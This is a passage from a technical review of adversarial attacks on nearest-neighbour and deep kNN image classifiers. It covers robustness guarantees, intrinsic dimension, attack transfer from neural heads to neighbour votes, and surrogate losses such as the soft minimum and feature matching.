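| None | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.100 |
| Aligned signs, budget 4/255 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.004 |
| Aligned signs, budget 8/255 | 0.546 | 0.546 | 0.454 | −0.093 |

The label changes once the budget exceeds 0.1/(2 × 3.072), or about 4.15/255. The smaller budget is just below this threshold, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is well above it.

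With random signs, a budget of 8/255 typically moves *z* by only about 0.002. But tiny aligned changes can add up and affect the neighbour rule, as Goodfellow and colleagues described for linear scores.

### One fixed direction or many

A neural head is also affine in *z*. If its weights for the right and wrong classes were *a* and *b*, and its offsets were −|*a*|²/2 and −|*b*|²/2, the right class's score would exceed the wrong class's by *D*/2. The two classifiers therefore have the same form for one pair of references.

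The neural classifier's head has one direction for each pair of classes, so ten classes give 45 directions, which are the same for every image. The nearest-neighbour rule has one direction for each pair of training images from different classes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which makes 25 million such pairs for any two classes and more than a billion in all. Most of these pairs are never the nearest ones for any realistic image, but the rule's direction still changes whenever the nearest right-class or wrong-class image changes.

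*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes the result as a Voronoi diagram. Each reference's cell contains all the points closer to it than to any other reference, and the classifier's boundary consists of the flat walls between cells with different labels. To reach the cell of *b*, an image must end up on *b*'s side of the bisecting surface between *b* and every right-class reference, including those that were not the nearest at the start.

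A single-step attack can fail because the nearest reference changes as the image moves. For example, suppose the image is at (0, 0), with correct-class references at (−1, 0) and (0.5, 0.9) and a wrong-class reference at (1.2, 0). The nearest correct-class reference is at (−1, 0), and an attack based only on that reference and the wrong-class one would move the image 0.1 to the right. But at that point the reference at (0.5, 0.9) is closer than both, so the label stays correct. Continuing to the right changes the label only after a total distance of 0.27. The shortest move that changes the label is 0.17 long and goes diagonally down and to the right, away from the reference at (0.5, 0.9).

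Wang and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class on MNIST, using 1-NN on raw pixels, and found that it depended on about 50 right-class references on average. Over 100 test digits, these perturbations had a mean l2 length of 1.49, compared with 1.85 for moving straight towards a nearby wrong-class digit. They showed that the shortest perturbation need not lie on such a straight line, contrary to what Sitawarin and Wagner had stated.

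The exact method for finding the smallest perturbation relies on the constraints being linear in the quantity that the attacker changes. For 1-NN on pixels, it can therefore compute this perturbation in polynomial time, whereas the same problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks. If an encoder maps the pixels to features before the vote, the constraints are linear only in the features, and the method loses its polynomial-time guarantee.

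The changing direction may matter less if the nearest wrong-class references tend to share a label. In *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) looked up the ten nearest wrong-class neighbours of each of ten digits in an MNIST network trained on FGSM images. Almost all the neighbours of a given digit came from one class, such as 8s for a 5. The neighbour rule and the head would then have a common target class. This is weak evidence because they compressed the features to two dimensions before looking for neighbours, which can make distant points look close.

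### What cosine distance changes

Cosine distance ignores the length of a vector. If *â*, *b̂* and *ẑ* are *a*, *b* and *z* scaled to length 1, the cosine distance from *z* to *b* minus the cosine distance from *z* to *a* is *ẑ*·(*â* − *b̂*), which has the same sign as *z*·(*â* − *b̂*). The boundary for a fixed pair is still flat, but it now passes through the origin.

The label therefore depends only on the direction of *z*, and turning a longer vector by the same angle requires a larger movement. In the earlier example with a cat at (3, 3) and a dog at (1, 0), a new image at (1, 1) has to move by 0.54 to cross the boundary between them. An image at (2, 2) points in the same direction but has to move by 1.08. An encoder with long feature vectors isn't necessarily safer, because its features may also respond more strongly to each pixel.

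Cosine similarity also changes the gradient. Differentiating *ẑ*·(*â* − *b̂*) with respect to *z* removes the part of *â* − *b̂* that points along *z* and divides the rest by the length of *z*. The division scales the gradient equally at every pixel, so it does not change an l-infinity step. Removing the part along *z* can flip the gradient's sign at some pixels, but that part is proportional to *ẑ*·(*â* − *b̂*), which is close to zero for an image near the boundary. The one-feature example has no cosine version because all positive numbers point in the same direction.

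### How far an image can move safely

The triangle inequality gives a guarantee that needs no gradient. If the feature vector moves by a distance *s*, its distance to any reference changes by at most *s*. The nearest right-class reference gets at most *s* farther away, and every wrong-class reference gets at most *s* closer. A 1-NN prediction therefore cannot change while

2*s* < distance to *b* − distance to *a*

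*On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) proves this for raw images. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (Touza, 2026) proves a version for learned distances that vary from place to place, with an extra constant that limits how quickly the distances can change.

In the one-feature example, the guarantee is exact because *z* lies on the line between *a* and *b*. The distances are 0.55 and 0.45, so the feature can move by 0.05 before it reaches the boundary. When *z* is off that line, the boundary is farther away than the guaranteed radius. For example, if *a* and *b* lie in perpendicular directions from *z* at distances of 1.2 and 1, the guaranteed radius is 0.1 but the boundary is 0.14 away.

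The guarantee applies to pixels only if there is a limit on how far a change in the input can move the encoder's features. A function is Lipschitz with constant *C* if it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of *C*. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) explains that linear and convolutional layers, ReLU, pooling and the usual normalisation layers are all Lipschitz, as is any chain of them. If the encoder has constant *C*, the prediction is stable for every perturbation whose l2 length is less than the difference between the two distances divided by 2*C*.

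An l-infinity budget must also be converted to an l2 budget, because changing each of *n* pixel values by up to ε allows an l2 change of up to ε√*n*. In the example, *C* is 0.001 × √3,072, or 0.055, and the guarantee covers l-infinity budgets up to 4.15/255, the same threshold found above. The two match only because all the weights have the same size.

For a deep encoder, the guarantee is usually far too conservative. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid *C*, but if each of 18 layers can at most double a distance, *C* is about 262,000. Few perturbations, if any, are stretched by the maximum factor in every layer, so a small guaranteed radius is only weak evidence that an attack exists.

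Hagai and Weiss also consider classes separated by some minimum distance. 1-NN is then robust on the stored images up to half that distance, because each stored image is its own nearest reference. For new images, they prove the same only in the limit of infinitely many references, when a reference of the correct class lies arbitrarily close to every image. For this argument to hold in pixel space at 8/255, CIFAR-10 classes would have to be about 3.5 apart in l2.

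### Reordering neighbours without changing the label

Most changes in the order of the neighbours do not change the label. If two cats swap places, the vote is the same. If a dog replaces one of five cats, the vote goes from 5–0 to 4–1 and the label is still cat. Touza gives separate conditions for a change in the label and a change in the set of neighbours. The 1-NN label depends on the difference between the distances to the nearest right-class and wrong-class points, whereas the set of *k* neighbours depends on the difference between the distances to the *k*-th and (*k* + 1)-th points, whatever their labels.

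The condition for keeping the whole neighbour set also guarantees that the label stays the same, but it is much stricter than necessary. With *k* = 5, the right class needs three votes for a majority, which it has as long as its third-nearest reference is closer than the third-nearest wrong-class reference. Since no distance changes by more than *s*, neither of these third-nearest distances changes by more than *s*, and the label cannot change while 2*s* is less than the difference between them.

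Suppose the right-class references are at distances 1.00, 1.02, 1.03, 1.05, 1.06 and 1.07, and the wrong-class ones are at 1.40, 1.42 and 1.45. The five nearest neighbours are guaranteed to stay the same only if the input moves by up to 0.005, half the difference between 1.06 and 1.07. The label is guaranteed to stay the same if the input moves by up to 0.21, which is 42 times as far.

It is harder to say whether a larger *k* protects the label in practice. Wang and colleagues computed bounds on the smallest label-changing perturbation for 100 MNIST digits, using only 0s and 8s. The lower bound is a guarantee, and the upper bound comes from the best attack they found:

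| Number of votes | Guaranteed l2 length | Length of the attack found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 | 2.49 |
| 3 | 2.23 | 3.09 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 3.42 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.79 |

The attack needed longer perturbations as *k* grew, as one would expect if votes among more neighbours were harder to overturn. But the guarantee became slightly weaker, and for *k* above 1 the attack chooses its target references by a rule of thumb that may get worse as the number of combinations grows. The true value for nine votes could be anywhere between 2.18 and 3.79.

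Voting over more neighbours can also cause errors. If an image lies in a small cluster of its own class, its nearest neighbour may belong to the correct class while most of its nearest nine belong to the wrong one.

*An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (Furon, 2020) cites a result by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri that, when classes overlap, a fixed *k* gives no robustness in the limit, and *k* must grow at least as fast as √(*dn* log *n*) for *n* references with *d* features. For 50,000 references and 64 features, this is about 5,900, ignoring an unknown constant. A CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 training images, so the result offers little practical guidance on choosing *k* for that dataset.

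### Why the distances become so similar

The guarantee depends on the difference between two distances, and in high-dimensional data that difference can be small compared with the distances. A squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate, and with many independent coordinates, the large and small terms average out. If the features were 64 independent Gaussian numbers, distances between random pairs of points would vary by about 9% around their average, compared with about 50% for two features. Schulte and Rügamer summarise the classic result that the distance to the nearest neighbour approaches the distance to the farthest one as the number of dimensions grows.

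Real features depend on one another, so the number of coordinates is a poor guide to their effective dimension. Researchers instead use the local intrinsic dimension, ℓ, which measures how quickly the number of references grows with distance from a point. The number within radius *r* grows in proportion to *r*^ℓ. On a flat sheet, ℓ is 2, so doubling the radius gives four times as many references. At ℓ = 30, increasing the radius by just 2.3% doubles the number of references, so the second neighbour is typically only slightly farther away than the first.

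In *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016) turned this into a theorem about attacks. They move a test point straight towards its *k*-th neighbour and ask what fraction of the distance it has to cover before that neighbour becomes the nearest. For a large enough data set, a fraction slightly above 1 − (2*k*)^(−2/ℓ) suffices in expectation. With *k* = 100 and ℓ = 60 this is 16%, and it tends to zero as ℓ rises. The theorem covers only fractions below one half, so for *k* = 100 it does not apply when ℓ is below about 15.

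Furon, a co-author of that work, later derived the full probability distribution for a closely related problem, in which the reference moves towards the query. To get from rank *k* to first place, it has to cover about ln(*k*)/ℓ of its distance when ℓ is large. Furon's formula gives these medians:

| Local intrinsic dimension | Second neighbour to first | 100th neighbour to first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.9% | 63% |
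| 10 | 6.7% | 39% |
| 30 | 2.3% | 15% |
| 60 | 1.1% | 8% |

The dimension matters much more than the rank, because the rank enters only through its logarithm.

Moving the image instead of the reference requires a similar distance. Suppose the right-class reference *a* is 0.9 times as far from the image as the wrong-class reference *b*, and the two lie in perpendicular directions from the image. Moving *b* 10% of the way to the image makes the two references equally distant, as does moving the image 9.5% of the way to *b*. Moving the image in the direction *b* − *a* takes only 7% of the original distance to *b*, because this also moves the image away from *a*.

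### Testing the argument

In 2016, Amsaleg and colleagues measured the required fraction for 10,000 test images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, using features from deep networks, and found that it fell as the estimated dimension rose. It fell more slowly than the theorem's curve, which they attribute to the limited number of reference points. On a billion image descriptors of an older, hand-designed type, only 22 of 10,000 queries needed a larger fraction than the theorem's curve gives. This is partly because the curve is easy to stay under at low dimension, where it is above half of the distance.

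The theorem describes average behaviour as the sample size tends to infinity, and Amsaleg and colleagues warn against applying it to any particular test point. Furon disproves a stronger claim in a journal version, *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (2020), that any perturbation slightly above a threshold of 1 − (1/*k*)^(1/ℓ) is certain to make the *k*-th neighbour the nearest. For the 100th neighbour, a perturbation exactly at the threshold succeeds only 37% of the time, whatever the dimension.

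A more serious problem is that the estimate of ℓ and the required perturbation both depend on the same distance ratios. Furon estimates the dimension ℓ by averaging the logarithms of the ratios of the nearest neighbours' distances to the *k*-th distance, and the required perturbation is 1 minus one of those ratios. When the neighbours are all at similar distances, the estimated dimension is high and the required perturbation is small, almost by construction. The shape of the distribution fits well in the experiments, but this cannot establish that high dimension causes the required perturbation to be small.

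Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true intrinsic dimension cannot increase from one Lipschitz layer to the next. Yet the usual estimates rise in the early layers of many networks, so they can't be tracking the true dimension. In the language models they examined, all neighbour distances grew by similar amounts in these layers, which pushed their ratios towards one. The number of coordinates stayed at 4,096 throughout, so it did not cause the rise. Only the ratios matter to an attacker, so the practical conclusion still holds if "high intrinsic dimension" is taken to mean "neighbours at similar distances".

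*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which estimates of intrinsic dimension were lowest in the final feature layer, at a tenth of the number of coordinates or less. Neighbour votes usually take place in a late layer, where the argument should therefore be weakest. But Furon's estimates for CIFAR and ImageNet features with 2,048 coordinates were often above 30, which is high enough to make the closest neighbours very easy to reorder.

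The argument's largest gap is that it concerns ranks and ignores labels. Furon assumes that all the distances from a query follow a single distribution. Data sets that mix true matches with unrelated items violated this assumption and required larger perturbations than predicted. A good encoder is trained to pull each class together, which creates a similar mixture. If all 5,000 cat references are closer to a cat image than any other reference is, the first wrong-class reference has rank 5,001. Even if the formula still held at that rank, moving this reference to first place at ℓ = 30 would mean covering about 25% of its distance from the query, compared with 2% for swapping the first two cats. Near the edge of a class, where labels mix, a small perturbation can change the prediction by swapping neighbours.

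The theorem also does not guarantee that any image produces the required features, and Furon points out that the encoder may be unable to reach them. Dividing the required feature movement by the Lipschitz constant gives only a minimum for the pixel change. How far a pixel change of a given size can move the features depends on the Jacobian, which the dimension of the feature space does not determine.

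Another theory attributes the weakness to the pixel space. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves that two-layer ReLU networks become easier to attack as the gap between the number of input dimensions and the intrinsic dimension of the data grows. Natural images do not vary along the extra dimensions, so training does not control how the network responds to changes there, and an attacker can use those directions. This theory explains how easily features move, so it is compatible with the neighbour argument, which is about how far they have to move.

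Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the effect of pixel count by using neural classifiers on the same pictures at four resolutions. Several earlier proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable assume that each class spreads smoothly over the space of possible images. The paper found that real classes occupy tiny regions that shrink rapidly as resolution rises, which made one of the best-known bounds vacuous, but attacks still became easier at higher resolutions.

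"Easier" here means that a smaller average squared change per pixel is enough. For one classifier, built on a frozen CLIP image encoder, the change needed to fool it on 90% of seed photographs fell tenfold as resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. But the number of pixels rose 39-fold, so the l2 length of the perturbation roughly doubled. Higher resolution therefore made the attack easier under a limit on average change per pixel, but harder under a limit on total length. The classifier resizes every image to 224 × 224, so the encoder's input size stayed the same, and resizing may account for part of the effect.

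## Perturbations aimed at the neural head, tested on neighbour votes

An attacker can also compute the perturbation without using the neighbours. The network's own head has a usable gradient, so the attacker runs FGSM on the head's cross-entropy loss and submits the perturbed image to the neighbour vote. The head and the vote use the same encoder, so a perturbation that moves the features far enough to make the head misclassify the image may make the vote misclassify it too. Whether it does depends largely on how well the head's gradient agrees with one computed to change the vote.

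### The alignment fraction

Let *v* be the input gradient that closes the neighbour gap, *J*ᵀ(*b* − *a*) in the earlier notation, and let *h* be the gradient of the head's loss. The best step within the budget, ε sign(*v*), lowers the gap *D* by about 2ε‖*v*‖₁. FGSM on the head takes the step ε sign(*h*), which lowers *D* by 2ε *v*·sign(*h*). It therefore achieves this fraction of the largest possible fall:

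alignment fraction = *v*·sign(*h*) / ‖*v*‖₁

Take four pixels with *v* = (3, −2, 1, −1) and *h* = (2, 1, 1, −3):

| Pixel | *v* | *h* | Change made by FGSM on the head | Contribution to *v*·sign(*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | +ε | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | +ε | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | +ε | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | −ε | 1 |

The contributions add up to 3 and the l1 norm of *v* is 7, so the fraction is 3/7, or 0.43. The second pixel moves the wrong way and cancels part of the others' effect. The fourth pixel matters most to the head, but this doesn't affect the vote because FGSM uses only the signs of *h*. In general, the fraction lies between −1 and 1, and when it is negative, attacking the head makes the vote safer.

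The fraction depends on which classifier the step is aimed at. The head-aimed step achieves 3/7 of the possible fall in the gap, while a step aimed at the neighbours would achieve 5/7 of the possible rise in the head's loss.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the same kind of ratio for an attack computed on one classifier and tried on another. Under an l2 budget, the ratio is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 8/15, or about 0.53, in the four-pixel example. The paper compares the gradients of two losses, but a neighbour vote has no loss gradient, so this section uses *v* instead.

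With an alignment of 3/7, the head-aimed step needs 7/3 times the budget to close the same gap. In the earlier one-feature example, a well-aimed step changed the label at 4.15/255. For an image with the same gap and the same ‖*v*‖₁ but an alignment of 3/7, the threshold would be 9.7/255. At the usual budget of 8/255, FGSM on the head would fail, but a step aimed at the neighbours would succeed.

The gradients should agree at least somewhat, because both pass through the same Jacobian and both start from a direction that leads away from the true class. By the chain rule, *h* is *J*ᵀ applied to a sum of differences *w*ⱼ − *w*ᵧ, each weighted by the probability of the wrong class *j*, where *w*ⱼ and *w*ᵧ are the head's weights for class *j* and the true class. The gradients should agree best when the head's second-ranked class is also the class of the nearest wrong-class reference. If the signs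 of *h* were unrelated to *v*, the fraction for 3,072 equally important pixels would typically have a magnitude of only about 0.02.

### How DkNN combines its layers

Papernot and McDaniel's DkNN results are an early test of how perturbations aimed at the neural head affect neighbour votes. Their networks were small, with three convolutional layers, which slide filters over the image, and a linear layer that produces the class scores. The network for traffic signs had an additional layer of 200 units. DkNN finds 75 neighbours using the output of each of these layers, including the class scores, and uses hashing to speed up the search.

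For each candidate label, DkNN counts the neighbours that disagree with it and calculates the share of held-out images whose count is at least as high. The label with the largest share wins, and that share is also DkNN's credibility score. The comparison with held-out images hardly affects which label wins. With four layers there are 300 votes, and the number that disagree with a label is 300 minus the votes for it, so, ties aside, the label with the most votes over all layers wins. *AdvKnn* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) writes the rule this way.

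A made-up attacked image illustrates what pooling the layers can do:

| Layer | True class | Attacker's class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 60 | 3 | 12 |
| Second convolution | 45 | 10 | 20 |
| Third convolution | 25 | 40 | 10 |
| Class scores | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Total | 130 | 128 | 42 |

All 75 neighbours in the last layer belong to the wrong class, and a vote in the third layer would also give the wrong label. DkNN still returns the right label by a margin of two votes.

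### The results from 2018

Papernot and McDaniel computed perturbations against the ordinary network and then tested both the network and DkNN on the same images. They used FGSM, BIM and the l2 attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed to find the smallest change that produces a wrong label. GTSRB is a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. The last two columns give accuracy:

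| Dataset | Attack | Budget (l-infinity) | Neural network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | – | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM, 100 steps of 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | None | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | None | – | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM, 20 steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
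| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | None | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | None | – | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM, 20 steps of 0.005 | 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | None | 3.0% | 74.5% |

DkNN was more accurate than the network under every attack, but its lead ranged from 7 to 94 percentage points. Under BIM, DkNN mislabelled more than four fifths of the images in each dataset.

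The networks behind these numbers were tiny by later standards, and even the smallest budget, 0.05, is about 13/255. BIM also had more room to correct earlier steps on MNIST, where its steps add up to four times the budget, than on GTSRB. On GTSRB they add up to exactly the budget, so a pixel reaches the limit only if all 20 steps go the same way.

### Why the order of the attacks changes

The Carlini-Wagner attack is at least as strong as BIM against the network, but it is by far the weakest of the three attacks against DkNN. This is partly because the attacks stop at different points.

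Carlini and Wagner minimise ‖δ‖₂² + *c*·*f*(*x* + δ), where *c* is a constant and *f* is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target class *t*, except that *f* never falls below −κ. The constant κ sets how far the target class must lead. Papernot and McDaniel used κ = 0, so *f* stops falling as soon as the target class draws level. After that, only shrinking δ can lower the sum, and this moves the image back towards the original. The final image therefore lies almost exactly on the head's boundary.

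Carlini-Wagner perturbations are short. On their own MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner needed an average l2 length of 1.36 to reach the easiest wrong class. FGSM at a budget of 0.25 produces a length of up to 7, or about 5 if clipping cancels half of the changes. The ratio is larger for small colour images, where the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and FGSM at the SVHN budget produces 2.8. The networks and datasets differ, so these figures give only the order of magnitude, but they suggest that the Carlini-Wagner attack moved the features much less than FGSM did.

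The attack also has no limit on perturbation size, so its accuracy figures are not comparable with those in the FGSM and BIM rows. With a large enough perturbation, it nearly always makes the neural head misclassify, so *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports the average length of the attack's perturbations instead of an accuracy.

Stopping at the head's boundary only partly explains the 94.4%. If the boundary of DkNN's vote lay slightly short of the head's about as often as slightly beyond it, about half of these images would fool the vote too. The vote's boundary apparently lay farther out in most cases. This is plausible because the attack looks for the direction in which the head is weakest, and the vote may not be weak in that direction.

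The 2018 table contains only κ = 0, the setting whose perturbations are least likely to transfer to another decision rule, so a larger κ would have been a harder test. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and tried perturbations from one on the other. The success rate rose steadily from κ = 0 and was close to 100% at κ = 20. *TREND* (2020) also found that κ = 0 gives low-confidence images tailored to one network, and that raising κ makes them transfer better but makes the perturbations longer.

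FGSM applies its whole perturbation in one step, and BIM keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so both can push an image past the decision boundary. On GTSRB, the network misclassified most of the FGSM and BIM images, often with a confidence above 0.9. A Carlini-Wagner image at κ = 0 can't have a confidence much above one half, since its two leading classes have almost equal scores. One would expect high confidence in the wrong class if the features had moved well into that class's region, where the stored neighbours also carry the wrong label.

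BIM does more damage than FGSM because it recomputes the gradient at each step. A quarter of the MNIST images did not cross the head's boundary under FGSM, so, unsurprisingly, many of them kept their neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel measured the difference between the two attacks but did not establish its cause. They hypothesise that BIM images "encode some characteristics of the wrong class".

They add that this would also explain why BIM perturbations transfer so well between models. That is hard to reconcile with Kurakin and colleagues' finding that multi-step attacks transfer somewhat less well than single-step ones. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) calls this result widely reported, but treats it as a popular belief that needs re-examination. The findings may be compatible, because DkNN keeps the encoder that BIM attacked, so a perturbation fitted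 closely to that encoder loses little of its effect. It loses more when the features change, and on hand-designed features FGSM hurts kNN more than PGD, according to *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026).

### Neighbour labels, layer by layer

Papernot and McDaniel attribute DkNN's recovered accuracy to the first layers, where they say an attacked image's neighbours still belong to its original class. Their published plots address this slightly less directly, by counting how many different labels appear among the 75 neighbours at each layer and how many of those neighbours match the network's final prediction.

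The number of different labels among the neighbours falls from the first layer to the last for both clean and attacked images, but in the early layers it is higher for attacked images. Attacked images also have fewer neighbours whose labels match the network's prediction, which is usually wrong for these images. Carlini-Wagner images have especially few such neighbours, and Papernot and McDaniel call this the likely reason DkNN labels so many of them correctly. A neighbour that disagrees with the wrong prediction may not have the true label either, so the counts support the claim about early layers but do not prove it.

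Sitawarin and Wagner show the labels of the five nearest neighbours in each of four layers for one handwritten 6. All 20 neighbours of the clean image are sixes. After an attack, most are fives, including almost all of those in the last layer, but those in the first layer are still generally sixes. This is only one digit, but the attacks targeted DkNN's own features, so one would expect them to disturb the first layer more than an attack aimed at the head does.

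The alignment fraction may help explain the pattern. Each layer has its own nearest references and Jacobian, and therefore its own *v*. In the first layer, *v* depends on one set of filters and should look roughly like a filtered difference between two digits. The head's gradient *h* has passed back through all the layers, and its signs need not match that difference. Papernot and McDaniel also point out that each layer can magnify a small perturbation, so the features move least in the first layer. Confirming this explanation would require measurements of the alignment fraction at each layer, which they did not report.

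If early layers are responsible, a vote at one late layer should do worse than DkNN. Li and colleagues tested this with head-aimed FGSM and BIM, including on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing:

| Dataset | Attack | Vote at the last convolutional layer | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 44.5% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 23.6% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM | 15.3% | 17.9% |
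| FashionMNIST | FGSM | 23.2% | 31.7% |
| FashionMNIST | BIM | 5.8% | 16.3% |

The DkNN figures for MNIST and SVHN match the 2018 figures to the last digit, so they are probably not an independent replication. The single-layer figures are new, and DkNN does better in every row.

How much the other layers contribute varies a lot between datasets. Under BIM on MNIST, accuracy was 0.7% for the network, 2.1% for the single-layer vote and 16.8% for DkNN. Replacing the head with a late-layer vote therefore added only 1.4 points, and the other layers supplied nearly all of the gain. On SVHN the corresponding figures are 4.7%, 15.3% and 17.9%, so most of the gain came from the single-layer vote. This comparison is rough because it combines numbers from two papers, but early layers clearly do not account for all of the gain.

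### An ordinary network as a control

The comparison in the 2018 table favours DkNN because the attacker chose each perturbation to make the network fail. Any classifier that makes different mistakes will look better on those images, even if it is no harder to fool.

Lee, Seok and colleagues (2023) tested an extreme case in *Modified kNN Classifier in the Output Vector Space for Robust Performance*. For each of 12 networks, they collected perturbed ImageNet images that the network misclassified, so its accuracy was zero by construction. They then relabelled each image by choosing, from the network's five top classes, the one whose nearest training examples had class scores closest to the image's on average. This rule labelled 18.7% to 41.5% of the images correctly at a perturbation size of 1 on their scale, but only 4.6% to 12.9% at a size of 16. On clean images, its error rate was 3 to 4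 percentage points higher than the networks'. The neighbour vote recovered some labels near the head's boundary but lost most of that advantage as the perturbations grew, which fits the explanation for the Carlini-Wagner rows.

A second network with no defence makes a better control. Li and colleagues tested MNIST perturbations aimed at the neural head on LeNet5, another small network, trained only on clean images. LeNet5 correctly labelled 68.4% of the FGSM images and 47.5% of the BIM images, while DkNN, which shares its encoder with the attacked network, correctly labelled 54.9% and 16.8%. By this measure LeNet5 would be more robust than DkNN, yet a white-box attacker could easily fool LeNet5 by computing the gradient on it directly.

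The table is therefore good evidence of a mismatch between the loss that the attacker raised and the rule that chose the label. It gives an upper limit on DkNN's robustness, which is loose where the mismatch is large. An attacker who knows the rule can replace *h* with a gradient computed from the neighbours. When Sitawarin and Wagner did so, DkNN's accuracy on MNIST fell to 17.44% at a perturbation budget of 0.2, whereas FGSM had left it at 54.9% with a larger budget.

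## Aiming the gradient at the neighbours

A neighbour vote has no usable gradient, so an attacker who wants to run FGSM or BIM on it needs a surrogate loss, a smooth function that rises as the vote gets closer to changing. Five such losses from 2016 to 2021 differ mainly in which reference points they include and how they weight each one.

### The soft minimum

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, needed to run FGSM on a 1-NN classifier that compares raw MNIST pixels. They replaced the choice of the nearest reference with a soft minimum, which gives every reference a weight that falls quickly with its distance *d* from the image:

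*p*ᵢ = exp(−*d*ᵢ²) / (exp(−*d*₁²) + exp(−*d*₂²) + …)

A class's probability is the total weight of its references, and the loss is the usual cross-entropy. Suppose two cat references are at squared distances of 1 and 3 from the image, and a dog reference is at 1.5. Plain 1-NN returns cat and doesn't show how close the dog is. The soft minimum gives cat a probability of 0.65 and dog 0.35, and both change smoothly as the image changes.

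The gradient of this loss has a simple form. Let *P* be the true class's probability, and let *ā* and *b̄* be the weighted averages of the right-class and wrong-class references. The gradient with respect to the image is

2(1 − *P*)(*b̄* − *ā*)

When one right-class reference *a* and one wrong-class reference *b* are much closer than all the others, the loss becomes ln(1 + exp(−*D*)) and its gradient becomes 2(1 − *P*)(*b* − *a*). This gradient has the same signs as the best step for closing the neighbour gap *D*. If an encoder comes before the vote, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by *J*ᵀ, as before.

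The soft minimum can favour a different class from 1-NN, the rule it replaces, because the weights of more distant references add up. If one dog is at a squared distance of 1 from the input and four cats are at 1.5, 1-NN returns dog, but the soft minimum gives cat a probability of 0.71. Papernot and colleagues also designed it only for *k* = 1, while DkNN uses 75 neighbours at each layer.

### Underflow

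In single precision, the usual number format, the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and anything much smaller becomes zero, which is called underflow. The exponential exp(−*d*²) underflows once *d*² exceeds about 104. Two CIFAR-10 images whose 3,072 values typically differ by 0.2 are at a squared distance of 3,072 × 0.04, or about 123. If every reference is that far away, every exponential is zero and the soft minimum is zero divided by zero.

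Subtracting the smallest squared distance from all of them first prevents this and leaves the weights unchanged. Saturation can still occur, as it does in neural heads, because a large neighbour gap has the same effect as a large lead in class scores. Suppose the nearest right-class reference is 5 away and the nearest wrong-class one is 7 away. Their squared distances differ by 49 − 25 = 24, so 1 − *P* is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. *P* then rounds to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that pushes the image away from *a* can become zero. Above a gap of about 104, the pull towards *b* is also zero.

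As with a saturated head, a tiny gradient does not weaken a sign step. But if every gradient entry underflows to zero, FGSM returns the original image and the classifier seems perfectly robust.

A common remedy is to divide the squared distances by a constant called the temperature. At a temperature of 10, the gap of 24 gives 1 − *P* = 0.08. But a very high temperature gives all references nearly equal weights, so the gradient points from the average right-class image to the average of all the others, regardless of which ones are close. The formula in *Transferability in Machine Learning* has no temperature. Using −*D* as the loss would avoid exponentials, but the step would then depend on only two references.

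### Matching a guide image

A surrogate can also do without labels. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, choose a guide image from another class and look for a perturbation that gives the original image nearly the same features as the guide:

minimise ‖φ(*x* + δ) − φ(*g*)‖², with no pixel value changing by more than ε

Here φ is the encoder up to some chosen layer and *g* is the guide. From the original image, the loss falls fastest in the direction *J*ᵀ(φ(*g*) − *z*), where *z* is that image's feature vector. This direction pulls the image towards the guide, but the loss has no term that pushes the image away from its right-class neighbours. It also has no exponentials, so distant references do not make it underflow.

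The method works very well on large photographs. Sabour and colleagues attacked a late layer of several networks with a budget of 10/255 and up to 500 iterations of the L-BFGS-B optimiser, using 100 random pairs of images for each network. The perturbed image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% of the pairs for Caffenet, an ImageNet classifier, and in 91% for a network trained to recognise places. Results were worse on handwritten digits and other small images, where the budget sometimes had to be so large that traces of the guide became visible.

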